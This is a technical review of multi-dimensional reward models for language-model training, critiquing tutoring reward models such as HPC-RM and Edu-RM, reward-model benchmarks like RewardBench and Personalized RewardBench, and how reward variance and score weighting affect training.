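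Nadaf reports a more basic problem with the method as his central finding. He took one pair of responses from each of three groups, swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response, and measured how much the reward changed. The components with the largest contributions were often not the ones whose swaps changed the reward most. In Skywork's helpfulness example, the last layers contributed most to the score, but swapping them had almost no effect, while swapping the first layer changed the score drastically. Over the three pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

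Two scores could thus have the same top contributors and still respond to different edits, or have different contributors and respond to the same ones. Running a set of human-checked edits through ArmoRM and recording all 19 scores would be a more direct test and wouldn't require looking inside the model.

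## A case from education: helpfulness, personalisation and creativity

Song and colleagues have published two versions of their tutoring study. The July 2025 version introduced a reward model called HPC-RM. For the 2026 version, they renamed it Edu-RM and replaced the data, the rating scale, the test of the reward model and the training algorithm. The 40-round training runs described earlier come from the 2026 version.

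| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | 8,000 | 27,390 for training, 500 for testing |
| Scale | 0 to 2 | 0 to 5 |
| Source of training labels | 100 experts, or language models | GPT-5 |
| Reward model built on | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Policy | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| Responses per prompt | 5 | 8 |
| Reward | Weighted sum of the three scores | Credit for bringing the group closer to full marks |

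### Good, average and poor teachers

In 2025 the team needed answers of varying quality, so it had language models play good, average and poor teachers replying to pupils with invented profiles. Each answer got a separate score of 0, 1 or 2 for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. One set of scores came from 100 education experts and another from language models. The team mixed probe items into the experts' work to catch careless scoring.

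Probe items don't measure how often two careful experts disagree about creativity, and the paper reports no kappa or other agreement figure. It also doesn't report how many answers got each score or how strongly the three dimensions correlate, so a large halo effect could go unnoticed.

The team trained one HPC-RM on the experts' labels and another on the language models' labels. For reinforcement learning, it used a weighted sum of the three scores as the reward in GRPO. The paper doesn't give the weights, so a reader can't tell how much creativity counted towards the reward. It also doesn't specify which of the two HPC-RMs supplied the scores.

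### What the agreement figures mean

For creativity, HPC-RM had an accuracy of 0.70 and a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with human labels, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 with model labels. The team cited its consistency results to justify using HPC-RM as a reward.

Accuracy, like raw agreement between annotators, is hard to interpret without the distribution of the labels. HPC-RM did better than giving every answer the same score, because a constant score can't correlate with the labels. But its correlation of 0.49 means that its scores account for only 24% of the variance in the labels.

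The paper doesn't specify which labels the team tested each version of HPC-RM against, so it's unclear whether the model really learned creativity better from language models than from experts.

| Labels used for testing | What the higher figure would mean |
|---|---|
| Each version against its own kind of label | Model labels are easier to predict |
| Both versions against expert labels | Model labels teach the experts' judgement better than the experts' own labels do |
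| Both versions against model labels | The experts and the language models disagree about creativity |

The reading in the table's first row is the most natural, and it gives the least support for preferring model labels. Random errors in the experts' labels would lower HPC-RM's correlation with them, just as annotators' errors lowered the correlations in HelpSteer2. Suppose both versions would have a correlation of 0.70 with error-free labels, and the language models' labels contain no random error. If the experts' labels had a reliability of 0.49, the observed correlation with them would be 0.70 × √0.49 = 0.49, the published figure. If their reliability were 0.3, typical of a single rater's creativity scores in other studies, HPC-RM's correlation with error-free expert labels would be 0.49 / √0.3 = 0.89. The version with the lower published correlation could then be the better judge of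 creativity.

Model labels can also be predictable for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues warn that a dataset labelled by a language model can't be more accurate than that model, and that language models tend to favour their own output. HPC-RM is a language model, so it may easily learn another model's biases, such as giving high creativity scores to long lists of ideas.

The model card for the released reward model, Shanghai Innovation Institute's *InnoSpark HPC RM 32B*, contains no accuracy figures, but it lists both the human-scored and the model-scored data as part of the release. Anyone with those files could still check some of this by counting the labels, correlating the dimensions, and training on one source while testing on the other. If the files keep each expert's scores separate, they could also calculate the missing agreement figures.

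### From many teachers to one policy

The test set includes good, average and poor teachers, so it contains large differences in quality. In training, GRPO compares five answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote to the same prompt, and these don't range from poor to good teaching. HPC-RM therefore probably has to detect smaller differences in training than in the test.

Psychological testing has a standard formula for the effect of a narrower range. If r is the correlation in the full test set, and u is the new spread of quality (its standard deviation) divided by the old one, then

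correlation in the narrower range = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

When r is 0.70 and the spread halves, this gives 0.35 / √(0.51 + 0.1225) = 0.44. For an r of 0.49, the result is 0.27. The table also shows the share of pairs that the scores would put in the right order, which is 50% for guessing. (For bell-shaped scores, the share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.)

| Spread of quality | Starting from r = 0.70 | Starting from r = 0.49 |
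|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 0.70 (75% of pairs) | 0.49 (66%) |
| Half | 0.44 (65%) | 0.27 (59%) |
| A quarter | 0.24 (58%) | 0.14 (54%) |

The formula assumes that the reward model's score rises linearly with quality, that its errors are as large on the policy's answers as on the test answers, and that the labels are exact. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, HPC-RM might make smaller errors on competent answers than on bad ones, in which case its correlation would fall less than the formula predicts.

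It is also unknown whether the spread halves. The standard deviation would halve if three quarters of the variance in the test came from differences between teacher roles and between prompts, since a quarter of the variance would then remain. This is plausible for a dataset built to contain bad teaching. The team could have checked by asking experts to score several of the policy's own answers to each of, say, 100 prompts. Those scores would also give the correlation within each prompt directly, without the formula.

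Scores that put 59% of pairs in the right order can still improve a policy if the errors are random. But if HPC-RM gives higher creativity scores to longer answers, this bias affects the ranking more when the answers span a narrower range of real quality, because their lengths may still vary just as much.

### Results of the 2025 training

After training, the policy's score rose from 56.54 to 58.06 on PersonaMem, which tests whether a model adapts to the information it has about a user, and from 4.10 to 4.29 on Edu-Values, which tests educational values. Neither score comes from HPC-RM, so both are outside checks on the reward model.

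The PersonaMem gain is small. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on such a difference would be about four percentage points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. The Edu-Values gain fits the team's definition of helpfulness, which includes ethical and social values. A policy trained to express those values should do better on a test of them, but that doesn't make it better at explaining school subjects such as fractions.

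The team also compared answers to 100 teaching scenarios from before and after training. One part of the paper names HPC-RM as the judge, and another names Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. If HPC-RM was the judge, the test shows only that training raised the score it was designed to raise. The three other language models would be a better check, but they may share any preferences HPC-RM learned from model labels.

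The 2025 results are evidence that training on HPC-RM did no obvious harm on these two benchmarks and probably helped a little. The paper has no control run with shuffled scores, which would have shown how much of any improvement came from the scores.

### New labels from GPT-5

For the 2026 version, Song and colleagues defined 330 scenarios, each a combination of subject, age group and task. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers for a scenario, then scored each answer against a rubric based on interviews with experts. The rubric has several indicators for each dimension, and the dimension's label is the average of their scores. GPT-5 then rewrote its own instructions to fix common weaknesses in the answers, reworded the parts of the rubric that didn't distinguish well between good and bad answers, and started again. The process stopped when the average score no longer rose, or after five rounds.

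A higher average can mean that the answers improved or that the new rubric is more lenient. To check for leniency, the team rescored two fixed answers per scenario in every round. A shift in the fixed answers' scores triggered a warning, but the team's procedure could still accept the round.

This produced 12,390 examples, selected from batches with rising scores. The team added 15,000 responses from two small models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, as bad answers. The 2026 data therefore has a similar problem to the teacher roles. Edu-RM can separate many good answers from bad ones by recognising the writing of a very small model, but this won't help it choose between two answers from a policy with 32 billion parameters.

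Edu-RM reads the question, the answer and one general rubric, and writes three whole numbers from 0 to 5. It is trained to write the correct digit, so if the label is 5, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to 5. Unlike with squared error, putting the rest of the probability on 4 is no better than putting it on 0. The model can still learn that 4 and 5 are close, because similar answers will have either label. Rounding also loses information. Averages of 3.5 and 4.4 both become 4, so GRPO can't learn from the difference between them.

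### What helpfulness means here

The helpfulness rubric is mostly about conduct. It lists respect for others, honesty, lawfulness, social responsibility and opposition to extremism. An answer scores 5 if it fully reflects these values, and 3 if it is generally neutral and gives little guidance about values.

This works for one of the paper's examples, in which a pupil asks about online attacks on a celebrity over charitable donations. It works less well for the question about one third and one quarter, because neither the cake answer nor the answer about a decreasing function offers guidance about values or needs to. Both might therefore get a 3. Edu-RM's general instructions mention factual reliability, so an outright error should lower the score. But an accurate explanation that a child can't follow would lose marks mainly on personalisation.

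A developer could easily read "helpfulness 4.8" in a training log as meaning that the tutor solves pupils' problems well. HelpSteer2's annotators used the same word for overall usefulness, so the two scores aren't comparable.

### Testing against expert labels

The 2026 version clears up the confusion about reference labels. Ten experts scored all 500 test pairs, and the most common rating became the label. None of the test questions appeared in the reward model's training data. The team compared two versions of Edu-RM, one trained on examples from GPT-5's first round and the other on examples from the full process. Both versions used the same number of examples and the same bad answers.

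| | Pearson, first round | Pearson, full process | Spearman, first round | Spearman, full process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Personalisation | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Creativity | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

These results are much better than those of 2025. Under the formula, halving the spread of quality would reduce the correlation from 0.89 to 0.71 for creativity, from 0.84 to 0.61 for personalisation and from 0.76 to 0.50 for helpfulness. The test set also leaves out the 15,000 answers from the small models, which would have made the test easier.

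The comparison between the two versions of Edu-RM isn't quite fair, though. The 500 test pairs come from the pool that the full process produced, and only one version had learned from that kind of material. Some of the improvement may come from this match and not from better labels. Answers written by the policy would have favoured neither version, and would have been closer to what Edu-RM has to score when the policy is trained.

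The figure for creativity is surprisingly high. If a single expert's creativity scores had a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten experts would have a reliability of 0.81, and a perfect scorer would correlate with that average at only about 0.90, which Edu-RM almost reached. It's more likely that these experts agreed unusually well than that Edu-RM is nearly perfect, perhaps because the rubric describes creativity through features that are easy to spot, such as several approaches, questions to the pupil and structured steps. The paper doesn't report how well the ten experts agreed, so this is a guess. If it's right, Edu-RM may be very good at detecting those features, but whether they amount to creativity depends on the rubric.

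Using the most common rating as the label also hides disagreement. Suppose four of ten experts rate an answer 5, three rate it 3 and three rate it 2. Its label is 5, although its average is 3.5. An answer that all ten experts rate 4 gets a lower label. The average would have kept more of the information in the experts' ratings.

Helpfulness has the lowest correlations, which may be partly due to its values-based rubric. Most answers were also probably near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to predict. The gap between Pearson (0.76) and Spearman (0.67) is consistent with this, since a few very bad answers can raise Pearson a lot but have little effect on Spearman, which depends only on rank.

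### An algorithm that depends on the level of the scores

The 2026 version replaces the weighted sum with a method called Ideal-point Policy Optimization. For each dimension, it measures how far the average of the eight responses is from the maximum of 5. It then removes one response at a time and checks whether the remaining group is closer to 5 or further away. A response earns credit if the group would be worse without it. Ignoring a small correction,

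credit on a dimension ≈ (2/35) × (response's score − group average) × (1 − group average / 5)

The last factor gives more credit for progress on weak dimensions. At the start of training, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged about 2.75 for creativity and 4.06 for helpfulness, so the factors were 0.45 and 0.19. A response one point above average on creativity earned about 2.4 times as much credit as one a point above average on helpfulness. The method averages the credits over the three dimensions and cuts the result by up to half if a response does well on one dimension and badly on another. The rest of the method works like GRPO.

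A reward model that scores every answer too low affects this method but not ordinary GRPO. If Edu-RM scored creativity one point too low, the true factor would be 0.25, and the method would be giving creativity almost twice the intended weight.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can't detect this kind of error, because both ignore a constant shift. The team would also need to report the average difference between Edu-RM's scores and the experts'. In the final evaluation, experts gave the untrained policy average scores of 3.12 for creativity and 4.58 for helpfulness, which would make the ratio of the factors 4.4 instead of 2.4. The discrepancy shows how much the ratio could change, but it only hints that Edu-RM was too strict, because the evaluation used different questions from the training.

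### Did the tutors get better?

The final evaluation is the best evidence in either version. The team selected 200 questions from interviews with school pupils. Two of five annotators rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. All five were researchers or doctoral students in educational AI.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 4.58 | 3.60 | 3.12 |
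| 7B, GRPO | 4.73 | 4.26 | 3.95 |
| 7B, new method | 4.79 | 4.32 | 4.09 |
| 32B, before training | 4.60 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| 32B, GRPO | 4.85 | 4.34 | 4.13 |
| 32B, new method | 4.89 | 4.52 | 4.29 |

Ordinary GRPO on Edu-RM's scores accounts for about 85% of the improvement in the mean of the three ratings, and the new method adds roughly 0.1 points. The paper trains each policy once and does not claim statistical significance, so the extra 0.1 could be partly luck. The rise of 0.8 to 1 point in creativity is too large and consistent to be luck.

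For the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the new method, the gains can be compared with those that Edu-RM recorded during training:

| Gain | Edu-RM | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Personalisation | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Creativity | 1.80 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

The experts' scores rose by between half and three quarters as much as Edu-RM's. The different questions may explain part of the gap, and the experts' scores also started higher, which left less room to rise. Even so, a developer with only the training log would have thought that creativity had improved almost twice as much as it had. Claude and the experts also disagree about personalisation, which only the pupil can really check.

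By the end of training, Edu-RM gave answers an average creativity score of 4.55. If nearly all the answers got a 4 or a 5, about 55% of them got full marks, and the policy could then learn about creativity only from the difference between a 4 and a 5. The correlation of 0.89 was measured over the whole test set, so it is weak evidence that Edu-RM separates 4s from 5s as experts would.

The experts and Claude scored the answers with the same rubric that Edu-RM uses, so their ratings can show that the policy learned what the rubric describes, but can't reveal a fault in the rubric. One of the paper's sample answers is to a pupil who calls herself introverted and asks about physics simulations. It ends by assuring her that introverts can think deeply too. This reference to her profile may well earn marks for personalisation, although it teaches her nothing about physics.

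Results are more mixed on tests with other criteria. ELMES is a set of teaching tasks, scored here by a large Qwen model, and some of its criteria aren't covered by any of the three dimensions. The 32-billion-parameter policy improved overall, from 3.61 to 4.36. But its score for staying in an appropriate role when explaining a topic fell from 4.3 to 2.7, and its score for how feasible its lesson plans were to teach fell from 4.1 to 3.5. The smaller policy also got worse on both criteria. Every score on a single criterion is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that each task had only about ten questions, so the exact sizes of these changes aren't reliable.

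The loss of feasibility is easy to explain if the reward favours many activities and perspectives. The role score probably fell for another reason, because it also fell when the team fine-tuned the policies on GPT-5's best answers without any reinforcement learning.

The same fine-tuning is also a useful control for the benefits. On EduBench, another set of teaching tasks, it left the 7-billion-parameter policy's score at 8.09, while GRPO raised the score to 8.69. So training with Edu-RM's scores improved the smaller policy in a way that copying good answers didn't. For the larger policy, copying alone gave about two thirds of GRPO's gain.

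### Rewards that involve a pupil

No independent team seems to have repeated either version of the study, and neither version measures whether pupils learn more. Other projects have tried to build learning into the reward. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor model through conversations with a simulated student, without human annotations. Their reward balances teaching quality against the student's success in solving the problem, and favours guiding the student over giving away the answer.

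Such a reward depends partly on something a program can check. If the tutor's explanation sounds creative but leaves the simulated student unable to solve the problem, the reward falls. The simulated student is the weak point, because a language model may already be able to do the maths it is supposed to be learning, or may be confused by different things from a ten-year-old. A developer would have to validate the simulated student against real ones, for example by checking whether the explanations that help it most also help pupils most.

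## Benchmark tests and whether they predict the result of training

Song and colleagues needed ten experts to test Edu-RM. Most developers start with a cheaper public benchmark, on which they can compare many reward models. A typical item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and random guessing would average 50%.

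With a multi-dimensional reward model, the developer has to combine each response's scores into a total before comparing the two responses, so the benchmark tests only the total. Suppose experts and a reward model score two tutoring answers like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Creativity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X, experts | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Answer Y, experts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
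| Answer X, reward model | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Answer Y, reward model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.67 |

The reward model gets this item right, although it ranks the two answers in the wrong order on both personalisation and creativity. If the developer doubles the weight on creativity, the experts' scores favour Answer Y by 3.25 to 3.00, while the reward model favours Answer X by 4.00 to 2.25. A benchmark with a separate label for each dimension would reveal these errors, but the best-known benchmarks have a single label per pair.

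### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark that many developers of reward models used. It has 2,985 prompts in four main categories, plus some older preference data that counts for half as much. ArmoRM, the model with 19 objectives, scored 89.0. A model that reads both responses together and picks one, also built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.7. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen weights scored 83.6, and Wang and colleagues give the results by category:

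| Category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference data | 74.9 | 74.3 |

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" credits ArmoRM's design for its improvement over the Bradley-Terry model. But ArmoRM also learned from ratings in eight datasets, in addition to the Bradley-Terry model's training, and the extra data may explain some of the gap. Training a single-score output on the same data would have separated the two effects. The comparison also tests only ArmoRM's total score, not any of its 19 individual scores.

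By 2025, the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 team considered it obsolete. Wang and colleagues also point out flaws that let a reward model score well for the wrong reasons. In the maths items, for example, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the wrong ones put it after a heading, so a model can tell them apart by format alone.

The Nvidia team switched to RM-Bench, which makes such shortcuts harder. For its chat items, GPT-4o writes a good response, and the worse response is a copy with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. Each response has a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings and lists. In the hard items, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The best model in the original RM-Bench results scored 70.1%. The Nvidia team reached 82.4% with a conventional reward model and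 85.5% with a generative one that averaged over 32 critiques.

RM-Bench also provides a controlled test of how response length affects a reward model's choices. The team's English reward model chose correctly 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong response was longer. The accuracy of a reward model trained on the multilingual part of the same dataset fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

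*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also makes the task harder. Most of its 1,865 items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing on them gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. The best model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, scored 84.1%. Its lowest score was 66.3%, on following precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". These results and those for RM-Bench are over a year old, so newer models may well do better.

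Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. If a model ranks the right response above any one wrong response 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the right response above all three only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

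The Ties part of RewardBench 2 has prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" gets 4, "green" gets 2 and "brown" gets 1. The ranking is right, but training would favour "red" over "green" more strongly than "green" over "brown". A similar test would suit creativity, where a reward model shouldn't push the policy towards a single idea.

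### Pairs that differ in fit to one user

General benchmarks can't test personalisation, because they treat the better response as better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate personalisation with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and is accompanied by that user's earlier questions and about five criteria for the answer they want. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the preferred response with the user's criteria in its prompt and the rejected response with instructions to avoid them.

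The rejected response is supposed to be just as good in general and fail only this user. Ma and colleagues had human annotators check this on a scale from 1 to 5, and rewrote the responses that the annotators found unsatisfactory. The final averages were:

| Quality | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
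| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The ranges cover the three subject areas. The pairs differ mainly in fit, as intended, but the paper's claim that they are equivalent in general quality is too strong. On questions about society, the preferred responses lead by 0.67 points in helpfulness. Some of this lead could be a halo effect, since the same annotator scored all four qualities. It could also be real, because a response that avoids what the user cares about is probably less helpful to most people too. The team divided the responses among five annotators, so it couldn't measure how well they agreed.

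Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, and scored 75.51% on society and 72.36% on the arts. Adding the user's criteria to its input raised its accuracy to between 97.8% and 99.1%. A judge that knows what the user wants can therefore easily tell the members of each pair apart.

The 75.94% is easy to misread because the reward models received no information about the user in the main test, so perfect accuracy would have required guessing what a stranger wanted. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between personal criteria and generally good advice. In one example, the user wants help with talking to a supervisor, and most people would prefer an answer that covers this. Differences in general quality probably contribute too, as does style to some extent. A simple classifier given only how often a response used words like "the" and "of"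 picked the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time, although, unlike the reward models, it was trained on examples from the benchmark.

The team then tested whether information about the user helps. Adding the user's earlier questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. The team instead trained a separate model to predict the user's criteria from those questions, and gave the reward model the predictions. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original result. A tutoring system that stores a pupil's past questions might likewise do better with predicted criteria than with the questions themselves.

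### Does the personalised benchmark predict training?

To test whether the benchmark predicts results in use, Ma and colleagues paired each of six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They used each reward model for best-of-n sampling with 16 responses and for reinforcement learning with PPO. A larger Qwen model then scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

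| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score after best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The reward model that scored highest on the benchmark was also the best for training. But the lowest-scoring model, which did little better than guessing, came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and result was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

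These numbers don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor. They rely partly on a ranking measure that reached 0.92 and 0.93, but putting the right model first earns about two thirds of the maximum on that measure. The correlation also rests on only six models. Ma and colleagues argue that the ranking is robust because they tested each reward model on hundreds of questions per subject, but this only makes each accuracy figure more precise. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise the correlation to 0.7 for best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO. There is no good reason to leave it out, but the change shows how much a single model can affect a correlation based on six. The benchmark did do better than two older sets of personalised preferences, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

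The PPO runs were also unstable. The policy trained with Skywork V2 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society. Two policies ended up worse than the untrained one. The team had switched off the KL penalty, so the results may depend as much on which runs collapsed as on which reward model captured users' preferences best.

### Creativity

The general benchmarks don't isolate creativity in this way. RewardBench 2 includes some writing requests, but the wrong responses go off topic or miss part of the request, so a reward model can score well without recognising an original idea. A creativity counterpart to *Personalized RewardBench* would need pairs of stories that match in fluency, length and faithfulness to the request but differ in originality. Several people would have to judge each pair, because people often disagree about creativity.

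There is some evidence from creative writing after training. The Nvidia team trained Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) with three reward models and tested it on Arena Hard, the set of 500 difficult questions, and on the creative tasks in WildBench, a collection of real user requests:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | WildBench, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 55.5 |
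| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 58.7 |
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| Nvidia's earlier model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 63.6 |

The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but produced the weakest trained policy, both overall and in creative writing, so RM-Bench would have been a poor basis for choosing a reward model here. JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct answers, ranked first the reward model that produced the best policy. Arena Hard uses a language model as its judge, and if that judge scores long answers higher, it would favour the policy trained with the English reward model, which also scores them higher. The policies also trained on different prompts, which came from each reward model's own training data. The comparison therefore can't show which cause matters most.

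### Studies that disagree about accuracy

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, found that more accurate reward models did produce better policies. They trained Alpaca, an early open chat model, with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on a well-known preference dataset after using GPT-4 to correct its labels. Human annotators then compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

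| Reward model | Accuracy on corrected data | RewardBench average | Policy wins | Policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 46.3% | 59.2 | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya | 70.2% | 66.0 | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia | 72.0% | 64.0 | 80% | 8% |
| Starling | 78.2% | 74.7 | 80% | 2% |

RewardBench ranks Ziya above Pythia, although Pythia produced a much better policy. The reward recorded during training was an even worse predictor of policy quality. It was highest for Beaver, which produced the worst policy, and lowest for Starling, which produced the best.

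In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found, by contrast, that higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies among the top reward models. They trained copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and compared the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between anonymous answers.

The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues compared reward models whose accuracy ranged from below chance to 78%, and any reasonable test would distinguish the best from the worst. Frick and colleagues studied models near the top of RewardBench, where small differences in score could come from the benchmark's flaws. The corrected data also resembles the prompts on which Liu and colleagues judged their policies, which makes it a better predictor than a general benchmark.

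Frick and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark. Part of it uses 32 answers that a single language model wrote to the same question, and a program checks which are correct. This resembles training, where the reward model has to compare answers from one policy. On pairs of right and wrong answers, ArmoRM chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with its score of 89.0 on RewardBench. The best reward model reached 69%. ArmoRM's RewardBench score is weak evidence of how it would do on a task like this.

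### Accurate scores that barely differ

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses that the policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score for the prompt)²

Four answers with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 can be in perfect order, but an algorithm that uses the differences directly will hardly change the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

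constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles. The result also applies to the true reward, the quality the developer actually wants.

They then prove, for a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for each response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that is nearly always wrong. The second result is possible because the reward model only has to score one good response far above the rest. The policy will then quickly learn to write that response, even if the reward model ranks all the others backwards.

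Their main experiment uses ArmoRM as the gold reward model, a stand-in for true human judgement. They trained five reward models on preferences that agree with ArmoRM's scores, using different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback and from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

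| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

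The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed scores than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the improvement had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

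The negative correlation comes from a small set of reward models that includes one designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which models are compared. They also found that accuracy matters more in longer runs, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, not their variance, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be why Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-n results, but describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal for PPO.

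The experiment used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but compressed scores should harm training less there, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the compression.

A developer who chose among the table's three trained models by their accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one that is worst at ranking the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that training a policy with such a model worked poorly and tended to raise that model's scores without raising ArmoRM's.

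The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and different reward models worked best for different policies. The lowest-scoring one had the highest variance throughout. It produced the largest gains in its own reward but, because it was too inaccurate, not the largest gains in ArmoRM's reward. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score.

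A developer who tests a reward model on the policy's own responses should record how much its scores on each dimension vary between responses, as well as how often it ranks the responses correctly. Creativity scores might rank the responses perfectly but differ by only a tenth of a point. If helpfulness scores differ by a whole point, creativity will have little influence on an equally weighted sum.

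## Turning several scores into one training signal

Developers usually combine a score vector into one reward with a weighted sum, as the 2025 tutoring study did with HPC-RM's scores:

reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × personalisation + w₃ × creativity

A dimension's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary, so the weights alone don't rank the dimensions by influence. If all eight responses to a prompt score 4.9 for helpfulness, helpfulness has no effect on that update, whatever its weight.

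### Weights and spread

Suppose the three weights are equal and the scores for responses to the same prompt are uncorrelated, with these standard deviations:

| | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of the reward's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 0.16 | 19% |
| Creativity | 0.8 | 0.64 | 76% |

Creativity accounts for about three quarters of the differences in reward, although the developer gave it only a third of the weight. These shares are the effective weights:

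effective weight of k = (w_k × standard deviation of k)² / sum of the same quantity over all dimensions

To give the three dimensions equal influence, the developer would have to set the weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

Correlated scores complicate this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with equal weights and very large groups,

correlation of score i with the advantage = (variance of i + its covariances with the other scores) / (standard deviation of i × standard deviation of the total)

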